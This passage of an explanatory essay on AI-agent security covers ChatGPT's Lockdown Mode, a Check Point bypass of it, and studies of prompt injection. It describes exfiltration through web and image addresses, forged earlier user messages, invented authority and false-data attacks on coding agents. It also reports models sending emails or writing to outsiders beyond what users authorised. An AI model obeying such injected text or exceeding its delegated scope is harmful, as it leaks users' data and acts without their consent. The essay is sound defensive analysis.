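*Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no technical details and no response from Apple as of 8 November. It also cites a report that such a video would be easy to fake and that Calif could have altered the phone before recording. A video without details doesn't confirm much, though BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* calls it the first confirmation that the mode can be fooled. Even if the video is genuine, Apple's statement could be true, because Calif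 doesn't sell spyware and the user had to accept the file.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI launched its own Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations, including businesses, universities and healthcare providers. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. From 4 June, OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Even users of the free version can turn it on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*.

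The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, sets out the effects in detail. As of November 2026 they were:

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Deep research, in which it searches many sources for a long report | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, an editing space | Off |
| Downloading files to analyse | Off, but users can upload files themselves |
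| Web browsing | Only pages that OpenAI has already stored |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, but it can still generate them |
| Connected apps, in personal accounts | Limited |
| Connected apps, in workspaces that an organisation manages | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | Unchanged |

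OpenAI says in its announcement that the mode "deterministically" disables tools. A program is deterministic if it always does the same thing in the same circumstances. When the mode is on, ordinary software withholds the tool, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the model detects an attack. Even if an injected email causes the model to request a web page, the software won't fetch it. A classifier that looks for suspicious text can't provide this assurance.

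"Deterministic" describes how each restriction works, but OpenAI may not have restricted everything that could carry data out. The help page says the mode doesn't guarantee that it will prevent exfiltration, and OpenAI offers no proof on either page.

The mode resembles a fence but is cruder, because it withholds the tools from the start of the conversation, whatever the model has read. This makes it less convenient, but the software doesn't have to determine which content is untrusted.

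### Alice's account number with the mode on

Suppose Alice uses ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode on, and ChatGPT's memory contains her account number. She uploads the attacker's email and asks for a summary. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the email's text from reaching the model, and the model may still follow any instructions it contains.

The model then tries to open a page on the attacker's website, with the account number in the page's address. The software looks for a stored copy of the page but almost certainly has none, because nobody has visited an address containing Alice's number. OpenAI says that no live request leaves the network it controls, so the attacker's server receives nothing. The model could try to put the number in an image's address instead, but ChatGPT doesn't fetch images from the web in this mode.

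So the mode is designed to block both routes by which Alice's number has leaked so far, and it does not depend on detecting that the email is malicious. But the summary can still be false. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page could lead to a wrong answer. The email could, for instance, cause the summary to list the attacker's telephone number as her bank's new one. If Alice then calls that number and reads out her account number, the attacker obtains it without using ChatGPT's tools.

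### Apps that administrators allow

A company's staff may need ChatGPT to read documents or update customer records, so Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app in a managed workspace. The administrator chooses which apps staff may use and what ChatGPT may do with each. OpenAI advises against enabling any app the administrator doesn't trust, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result.

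This second piece of advice is hard to follow. Suppose Alice's employer lets ChatGPT comment on a project board that outside contractors can read. One of the contractors sends the malicious email, which contains an instruction to put her account number in a comment. If ChatGPT complies, the contractor can read the number on the board, even though the app has worked correctly and no request has gone to an unknown website.

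Apps that only read data are safer, because they change nothing that an attacker could observe. But they can still bring in secrets that another app then sends out, so an administrator has to check the apps in combination as well as individually.

OpenAI's description of the rules for personal accounts has become vaguer since June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported then that the mode blocked live access to connected services and any changes to them, but let ChatGPT search copies of data it had already synchronised. By November the help page said only that the mode blocks live access and changes when they conflict with its security protections, so users can't tell from it which actions the mode still permits.

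Data can also leave through Codex. If Alice turns on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT but separately gives Codex internet access, the mode does not restrict that access.

### A route that was not on the list

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode that OpenAI had overlooked. ChatGPT can write the code for a web page and show the user a preview. OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, an isolated area where the page could not contact outside servers without the user's approval. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point used pop-up windows to get content out of the sandbox, and could then obtain the user's chat history with Lockdown Mode on.

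The attack could start with a malicious prompt or a shared conversation. In the desktop app, just having a conversation was enough, according to *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers on 18 September 2026, so users had nothing to install. Check Point retested to confirm that the attack no longer worked.

OpenAI's list of restricted functions doesn't include previews, so the data would have leaked even if the restrictions on browsing, images and downloads had all worked perfectly. Lockdown Mode therefore needs the same cycle of finding and patching flaws as other software. This flaw was in ordinary code, though, so engineers could fix it permanently.

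The finding is the main independent evidence on how well the mode works. It shows that the mode failed to stop one route until September, but not how many other routes there are or how often the mode has stopped an attack that would otherwise have worked.

### How the two modes differ

The shared name hides an important difference. Apple mostly blocks the ways into a phone, while OpenAI mostly blocks the ways out of ChatGPT.

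| | Apple's Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Spyware that exploits flaws in the phone's code | Injected text that makes the model send out private data |
| Mechanism | Keeps strangers' files, calls and web code away from vulnerable functions | Keeps private data away from tools that could send it out |
| Main cost | Most attachments, some websites and calls from new contacts | Agent mode, deep research, the live web and some apps |
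| Evidence | No spyware infection known to Apple as of March 2026, two attacks blocked, and one unconfirmed demonstration of a bypass | One confirmed bypass, which OpenAI has fixed |

Apple can block most attachments because people can usually manage without PDFs from strangers. OpenAI can't block text, because users want ChatGPT to read their email and an injection consists of ordinary words. OpenAI therefore has to let injections through and limit what they can do.

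An injection that reaches ChatGPT can only affect the conversation if it has no way to send anything out. This is an advantage over Apple's restrictions, because spyware that gets past them may take over the whole phone, including the microphone and every message.

The evidence for Apple's mode is also stronger, partly because the mode has existed for longer. Skilled and well-funded companies have had a commercial reason to defeat it since 2022. ChatGPT's mode was about seven months old when OpenAI fixed the flaw that Check Point had found, and OpenAI has published no figures on attacks with the mode on and off.

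### Why offer a strict mode at all

A lockdown mode lets people with a lot to lose protect themselves now, before anyone has solved prompt injection. They can use it without a proof about the model, and without the data labels or task-by-task policies that CaMeL and FIDES require. An executive preparing a takeover, for example, can turn it on in a minute.

When the mode is optional, the people who give up functions are mostly those who benefit most from the protection. Suppose that a leak would cost a company £1 million and that the mode lowers the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.1%. The mode then saves the company £9,000 a year on average, which may well be more than agent mode is worth to that executive. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes would lose the same functions and gain almost nothing. The percentages are invented, and no user could work out the real ones, but people often have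 a fair idea of how damaging a leak would be.

Willison has long argued that the most practical defence is to cut off the attacker's route for getting data out. He wrote of the mode, "This looks really good to me" (quoted in Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*).

ChatGPT's lockdown mode is also free, so people who can't afford an Apple device can use it. Access Now, which runs a digital security helpline, notes in *Information about Apple Lockdown Mode* that many of the people it helps are in that position.

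### The people it leaves out

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* objects that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Turning on Lockdown Mode can't make it safer to have an agent book a trip or compare suppliers, because the agent stops working. Despite its drawbacks, FIDES completed at least half of the benchmark's agent tasks on average.

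The Next Web says the trade is worth making for anyone who handles sensitive data, but calls the mode a "pragmatic concession". Willison similarly infers that OpenAI would have no reason to offer a stricter mode if ChatGPT's normal settings could reliably block a determined attempt at exfiltration. The mode doesn't weaken the normal settings, but people who keep them are still exposed.

OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Apple says much the same about its own, and Apple's argument is convincing because mercenary spyware is expensive and its buyers choose their targets carefully. But an injected email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can send the same one to a million people, including ordinary users, and wait to see whose assistant obeys it.

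Alice may also not know when to turn on ChatGPT's lockdown mode. Apple has sent alerts since 2021 to people it believes spyware has targeted, and Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* advises recipients to turn on Lockdown Mode. But a prompt injection can be invisible to the person it targets, and Alice would have to turn the mode on before asking for the summary.

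One compromise is to use the mode only for sensitive conversations. OpenAI allows users to turn it off for a single chat, so Alice could keep it on while she discusses her finances and turn it off to plan a holiday. However, the mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, which can carry details from one conversation to another. If her account number is in that memory, it may be available in the holiday chat, where a malicious hotel website could try to obtain it.

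### Elevated Risk labels

Together with Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for people who keep the risky functions on. The labels appear on a few functions in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, they describe what a function does, what risks it may introduce and when its use is appropriate.

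One of these functions is internet access for Codex. The label appears on the settings screen where a developer turns this access on and can limit Codex to certain websites and kinds of request. Those limits can stop a leak, whereas the label only warns that one is possible. A developer who needs Codex to look up documentation will probably read the warning and turn the access on anyway.

OpenAI says it will remove a label once it determines that advances in security have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It doesn't define "sufficiently", for example by setting a maximum attack success rate or requiring a test by outsiders. The company that sells the function decides when the warning disappears. A user who notices that a label has gone can't tell whether the function has become much harder to attack or OpenAI has become willing to accept more risk.

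## Whether the provable property is the one users need

The fence, CaMeL and the lockdown modes all work by refusing requests. A proof about such a system shows that certain tool calls never happen, or happen only when the labels permit them. But Alice also wants her assistant to act on the legitimate requests in her inbox, many of which come from people the software has no reason to trust.

Suppose Alice handles travel refunds at work and tells her AI assistant to pay every claim that the claimant's department head has approved. A claimant then emails to ask for £400 and says the department head has approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use a case like this to argue that most research on prompt injection is solving the wrong problem. The email contains no suspicious command for a filter to find, and whether the assistant should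 pay depends on whether the approval is real.

A designer could prove that the assistant never pays anyone on the basis of an email. This restriction would stop fraudsters from getting money this way, but it would also stop honest claimants. People who want the surrounding system to enforce security tend to treat this as a loss of convenience, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that an agent which can't act on a genuine approval has failed at its job.

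### Contextual integrity

They base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the context it takes place in. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the results are the same. The theory describes each flow by five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from disclosures to actions of any kind:

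| Parameter | Question about an agent's action | Alice's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The claimant, or someone posing as the claimant |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | Alice's employer, whose money it is |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment of £400 |
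| Transmission principle | On what authority would the agent act? | The department head's approval |

The same payment becomes a fraud if just the last entry changes from a real approval to an invented one. On this view, a prompt injection is an attempt to supply a false value for one of the parameters. A crude email telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and a polite one inventing an approval both claim an authority the sender doesn't have.

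*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) takes a similar view. Its example is an email containing the words "email the CEO", which are harmless if a user only wants a summary of the email but dangerous if an attacker planted them to get data out. The paper therefore proposes judging an action by whether its source had the authority to request it and whether it fits the user's task. This works well when Alice asks only for a summary, because then no outsider has the authority to have anything sent. It helps less with refunds, where Alice has agreed to act on outsiders' requests under a certain condition, because the assistant still has to find out whether that condition holds.

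### The impossibility argument

Suppose Alice receives 100 refund emails, of which 90 report a real approval and 10 an invented one, and her assistant cannot tell them apart. If it pays every claim, it pays ten fraudsters. If it pays none, it turns away 90 honest claimants. If it pays each claim with probability 0.5, it will on average pay five fraudsters and turn away 45 honest claimants.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first made this argument informally and have since added a proof. Let o be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including its history and the results of any checks. Suppose that one state of the world in which the action is appropriate and another, which an attacker can bring about, in which it is not, both produce the observation o. Any decision rule must then act with the same probability p in both, so that

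P(act in the attack) + P(refuse in the appropriate case) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of a half or more. A deterministic rule always gets one of the two cases wrong.

Attackers can also manipulate the agent's judgement of what is legitimate without misrepresenting who has authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if the claim is true, but a false claim would be an attack that works by appealing to the user's interests.

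The proof is correct, but its result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem applies only where two such states exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they don't show this for every deployment. If a trusted source told the agent whether the approval was real, the two observations would differ and the theorem would no longer apply. They reply that an attacker can invent endless contexts, while each checking method covers only some of them. They expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

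The theorem is also not specific to language models. A human clerk who had only the email would face the same choice, and so would a perfectly robust model. It is consistent with the proofs about leaks and forbidden calls, since an assistant that never pays on the basis of an email has chosen p = 0. The theorem rules out having both security and full usefulness when the evidence is missing.

### What the experiments tested

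To find out how current defences handle invented authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in a single clause. One claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither uses phrases typical of prompt injection.

They ran two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails and used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each separated the two versions. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email that claims authority than to a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

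This is unsurprising, because the detectors search for phrases that the emails don't contain. A careful reader could tell the versions apart, so a detector trained to do so might too, but it still couldn't determine which claims of authority were true.

The next experiment tested whether models stay within what the user asked for. In half of the cases the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should never have sent an email. In the other half the user asked for replies, so it should nearly always have sent one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version of it trained to resist injection by the MetaSecAlign method. The table shows how often each sent an email:

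| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claimed authority | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| With injection training | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The training made the model much worse at staying within the limits of the user's request. It may have taught the model to resist only obvious attacks, or it may have conflicted with the assistant's instructions, which allowed it to act whenever appropriate. The invented authority added only about four percentage points to the original model's failure rate and three to the trained model's. Both models therefore failed mostly because they ignored those limits, which they also did when nobody was deceiving them.

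Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. When told to flag suspicious content, though, the trained model flagged 54.6% of these emails, compared with 89.8% for the original.

One adaptive attack targeted Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios, none of which authorised the assistant to send anything. A second copy of the model wrote an attacking email, a judge model explained how close it had come to succeeding, and the attacker revised it. This cycle was repeated for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. The attack eventually succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, the successful email contained a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as genuine.

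The comparison favours the attacker, who had up to 45 attempts where the original emails had one. Even so, the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models. Their success rate was 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. In a variant, the researchers forbade forged messages and allowed only arguments, such as warnings of the harm that would follow if the assistant did nothing. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-5.2, though the attacking model often broke the rule by inventing an agreement.

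These results show that models are poor judges of who has authorised what. They do not test the impossibility argument, because in all 150 scenarios the right decision was to send nothing. A system that plans from the user's request alone, as CaMeL does, would never have called the email tool, however convincing the forged message was. The researchers had also told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, and its only tool was for sending email, so it couldn't check a claim. The impossibility argument applies to tasks like Alice's refunds, where the right decision depends on whether a claim is true.

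### False data without an instruction

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes attacks that leave the user's task unchanged but corrupt the data the agent uses for it. In one of them, a software developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in an online discussion. An attacker posts a comment that makes the model misread who wrote what. The agent then tries to apply the maintainer's fix but runs the attacker's command instead. This worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and all three companies have acknowledged the reports.

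Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to the AgentDojo benchmark and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2, along with 935 ordinary instruction injections. The instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, and at most 0.7% with any of the defences. Anyone who ran only these would have concluded that the agent was almost secure. The false data succeeded 49.1% of the time:

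| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable markers on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

With a detector for injected text, 50% of attacks succeeded, which was no better than with no defence. CaMeL without its policies let through 25%, because the attacks made the quarantined model return the wrong values. With its policies on but less strict tracking, it still let through 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that removed the "untrusted" label from values the quarantined model had extracted, and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

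The maintainer's case is similar to Alice's refund but easier to solve. The website records which account posted each comment and passes this to the agent's software, so the evidence exists, but the model loses it while reading. Ordinary code could compare the account with a list of maintainers before any command runs. Even a careful reading of the refund email can't establish whether the department head approved the claim, so the software has to get that evidence elsewhere.

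### Signatures, approvers and confirmation

A digital signature is one source of evidence. The department head signs each approval with a secret key, and the software checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can still write that the head has approved his claim, but he can't produce the signature.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, build a whole scheme on signatures. An authenticated prompt is a signed request that carries the text of the user's original request and a list of permissions. When an agent derives a smaller task from a larger one, the new task gets only the permissions that the parent task, the tool and the organisation all allow:

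A(new) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation).

Permissions can therefore shrink along a chain of tasks but never grow, as Rajagopalan and Rao prove. Their authenticated context is a record of the agent's history in which each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of what came before, so later tampering can be detected. The record can also contain attestations, which are signed statements that a step, such as an approval, has taken place. Alice's payment tool could require such an attestation before it runs.

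Rajagopalan and Rao report that the scheme detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms. One of them works for MACAW Security, whose platform they used, and the paper doesn't give full details of the evaluation, so the result needs independent confirmation. They acknowledge that the scheme doesn't verify intent or stop anyone from misusing legitimate permissions.

A signature shows where an approval came from, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that this doesn't make the content safe or correct. The department head may have approved an inflated claim, or a thief may be using her account. The signature also has to cover the claim number, the amount and the bank account, or an attacker could attach a genuine approval to his own claim. And if the head approves a claim in conversation, the software will refuse it until she signs something, so signatures make the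 assistant useful again only to the extent that people use them.

The software could instead ask the department head, using her address from the staff directory, never one from the email. This works without signatures, but it takes time, and a head who gets 50 such questions a week may start to answer yes without looking. Some claims can't be checked this way, such as whether the client will really leave, because nobody inside the company knows.

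This point underlies Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's remark that each method of checking covers only some contexts. The limitation is less damaging than it sounds, because the software can pay refunds securely by verifying only the one fact that Alice's rule requires. It can ignore any other claims in an email, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing them. An honest claimant with an unusual case, however, will need a person to handle it.

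The third option is to ask the user, but the evidence for this is discouraging. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked on anything, but according to Choi and colleagues it told the user only that it wanted to click an element, not which one or why. The coding agents showed the user the command and the model's reasoning, which repeated the false claim that the maintainer had recommended it. An automatic reviewer did little better, referring 14 of the 108 attacks to a human and giving the right reason for only one of those.

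Choi and colleagues infer from these messages that users would be misled, but they did not measure how people respond. Still, the messages were obviously flawed because they relied on the model's account of events. A better message would show facts the software had obtained itself, such as that the comment came from an account with no role in the project. Asking Alice about the refund would help less, because she knows no more about the approval than her assistant does and would have to ask the department head.

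### Turning a request into a rule

Even with good evidence, somebody has to write a rule that says what to do with it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a program that checks each of an agent's actions against rules in the logical language Datalog. One of their examples is:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
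```

This means that the software must block action a if a is a protected call without approval. FORGE guarantees that forbidden actions never run, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. The second condition matters most for Alice. If the software records an approval because an email mentions one, it can pay the fraudster without breaking the rule.

The rule may also be wrong. The one above doesn't specify whose approval counts or what that approval covers, and as Palumbo and colleagues point out, enforcement can't add a condition that the rule's author left out. They also tested FORGE on simulated customer service for an airline, where some rules refer to the reason a customer gives for cancelling. A customer can satisfy such a rule by lying about the reason.

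Most users would state their wishes in ordinary language and leave a model to translate them into a formal policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a natural criterion for a correct translation: the request and the policy should permit the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. No procedure can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous and any automatic check must first interpret it, in a way that may be wrong.

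Translation fails more often when users leave more unsaid. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) had models turn 450 help-desk requests into rules for access to a computer network. GPT-4.1 was right on all the requests that named the person and the service, and on 94.7% of those that only implied what the user needed, such as a complaint that a service isn't working. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.7% and 9.3% on the same two kinds of request. These rules have a fixed form, stating mainly who may use which service from which device, so they are easier to write than rules for an assistant that does many kinds of work. For open-ended tasks, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that reported an error rate below 10% in the meaning of the translation, although more than 90% of the output was formally valid. *Structured Decomposition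 for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also concludes that interpreting the request is harder than writing the code.

A second model can review the translation, but it will miss some mistakes. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted, such as a rule about a "patient record" where the original sentence mentioned only the "patient MID". Real errors were harder to find. The translation of 714 sentences contained 31, and the model, together with some fixed checks, caught 24 while sending 73 sentences to a human. An enforcement program would have applied the seven mistranslations that were missed.

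People also fail to mention limits that seem obvious to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email made two requests. The user had authorised the first, an internal job such as updating a tracker, but not the second, writing to someone outside the organisation. Although no attacker was involved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. That instruction would also be easy to turn into a formal rule, but only if the user thinks to give it.

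Examples of normal requests can supply some of what users leave out. In another 300 scenarios, the models received a request that went beyond what the user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out these requests 29.9% of the time when it had seen no earlier requests and 7.0% when it had seen some legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker who can influence the earlier requests could use the same effect to make the agent more permissive.

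### What would settle the dispute

Neither side can be right about all tasks, since the theorem applies to some and not to others. For a given class of tasks, the question becomes whether a legitimate case and a feasible attack can look the same after every practical check. Answering it takes three steps:

1. State in advance which requests the agent should carry out, in terms precise enough for two people to agree on each case.
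2. List the facts on which this depends, and for each one a source that the person making the request doesn't control.
3. Look for a case that an attacker could create, that the agent should refuse, and that matches a legitimate case on all of these facts.

If the third step reveals such a case, no defence can be both secure and fully useful for this class, and Alice's employer has to choose which error to accept. If someone can show that no such case exists, a rule based on those facts gives the right answer every time. A proof that the software enforces the rule would then give Alice the property she needs.

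Refunds probably pass this test if the assistant pays only when the finance system holds an approval for the same claim, amount and bank account. An attacker would then have to alter that system or deceive the department head to get money, and neither is an attack on the assistant. A request to "deal with whatever my clients need" fails the test at its first step.

Researchers could check the answer by giving an agent a mix of true and false claims and access to the sources on the list, and letting attackers adapt to the defence. They would then report the share of false claims accepted, the share of true claims refused and the number of times a person had to step in. Low figures for all three would count against Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument for that class of tasks. If the agent still often refused true claims after every practical check, that would support their argument.

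The closest existing result comes from CaMeL, which under its strictest tracking stopped all the false-data attacks but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. This doesn't settle the question. A task may have failed because it depended on a fact that nobody could verify, as the impossibility argument implies, or because the labels were too crude to reflect evidence the software already had. Sorting the failed tasks by cause would show how much of the loss better engineering could recover.

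## Whether a proof holds once the agent is deployed

Suppose Alice's employer has a refund rule that always gives the right answer, and someone has proved that the assistant's software enforces it. The proof applies to a mathematical description of that software. The product Alice uses, which displays images, remembers old conversations and connects to other companies' services, may not match that description. Operating systems provide the best evidence of how much such a mismatch matters, because one of them has had a proof since 2009.

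### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the computer's memory and decides what each program may access. seL4 is an unusually small kernel that leaves jobs such as storing files to ordinary programs. Its developers first proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. People wrote the proof, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Dongol used the same program for his theorems about agents.

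Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, gives figures for the kernel's proof on its *Proof Statistics* page. The 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new tools, and the group thought it could repeat the work in fewer than ten. Testing and student projects found 16 bugs before the verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

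Functional correctness is of little use if the specification is insecure, so the developers also proved security properties of the specification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three. Integrity means a program can't change data without authorisation, and availability means it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality, an information-flow property, means it can't learn other programs' information without authorisation. A further proof connects the C code to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Not every version of seL4 has all of these proofs. For 64-bit Arm processors, the developers didn't complete the confidentiality proof until 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

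The proofs rest on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- A few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Caches are small, fast stores of recently used data.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and leaves it in a correct initial state.
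- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass.

The Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false. The model leaves out timing, so a program may still get information from how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on mechanisms that would close these timing channels.

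The owner also has to configure the system correctly. The integrity theorem doesn't protect two programs from each other if someone has given them permission to write to each other's memory.

### How the proofs have fared

The seL4 Foundation reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, which is now about 10,000 lines long. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. This is the Foundation's own account, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so outsiders could check it.

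In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation fixed a critical fault in its kernel that also affected verified versions. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) explains that the kernel sometimes performed cache maintenance on a page of memory without checking that the page was still mapped to an address. A program with enough permissions could use this to crash the whole system. The fault was present in every earlier version for certain 32-bit Arm processors. The proofs did not rule it out because they assume that cache maintenance works.

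The same release fixed a fault that let one program corrupt a value that another had left in a processor register. The fault also affected verified versions, because the proofs assume that the kernel switches registers correctly between programs. A third fault let attackers run their own code inside the kernel, but only in an unverified configuration.

None of these faults disproved a theorem, but they could still crash a computer. For the next release, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover and fixed more problems, several of which Anthropic had reported.

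### What made seL4 verifiable

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a kernel designed to make verification tractable. The kernel is small, and programs can make only a fixed set of requests to it, each with an exact specification of what it should do. It also changes slowly enough that the proofs can be kept up to date, though a large new feature for real-time systems took years to verify.

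An agent's reference monitor can share most of these features. Comparing a tool call with a list of permitted tools takes little code, and the specification is short. If the seL4 group could now verify 7,500 lines in ten person-years, a monitor of 1,000 lines would take a little over one person-year, assuming effort grows in proportion to length.

The rest of an agent's software is much less like seL4. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an ordinary computer has layers, each with rules about its own kind of object. The kernel controls which files a browser can write to, and the browser controls which cookies a website receives. An agent turns a general request directly into commands and web requests, with no layers in between to apply such rules. A verified kernel could limit Alice's assistant to a single network connection, but it couldn't tell whether a message on that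 connection contained a harmless summary or her account number.

### Seven assumptions about the product

PlanTERS, Dongol's framework, shows that a fence prevents leaks for a wide class of model behaviours, provided that the product meets seven assumptions. Ordinary features can break each of them:

| Assumption | What it requires | A feature that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | An agent that revises its plan as it works |
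| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every tool call and every read of an untrusted source, one after another | A built-in browser with its own internet connection |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the model's input only after the monitor allows the read | An email app that adds new messages to the model's input as they arrive |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | An automatic reply telling the sender that a request failed |
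| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | A reply window that loads images |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | Long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to the sources that the agent trusts | A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations |

Dongol himself mentions the browser, the images, memory and the calendar.

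The order of events matters for mediated reads. If an email reaches the model before the fence has withdrawn the web tool, the model can obey instructions in the email while the tool is still available. An agent that makes several tool calls at once risks a similar problem unless the monitor puts them in order.

The calendar poses a different danger because a trusted input can give the agent extra tools. If the software trusts everything in Alice's calendar, an attacker's invitation could restore the agent's access to the web tool that the fence had withdrawn.

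Some of these assumptions are realistic. Dongol notes that the AgentDojo benchmark's test software satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads, because it checks every call before carrying it out.

However, many agents fall outside the theorems. Dongol compares what an attacked agent leaks with what the same agent would leak if it never obeyed untrusted content, and this comparison needs a fixed plan. If the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, there is no such plan. The theorems also exclude tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. And they assume that neither secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys, but a real model may well try something else after a refusal.

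### Three failures in real products

The network test that Claude Code ran without human approval is the simplest case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the command also looks up a name on the internet, and that this lookup could carry a secret to the attacker. The permission check worked as intended, but the list of commands that needed no approval should not have included this one.

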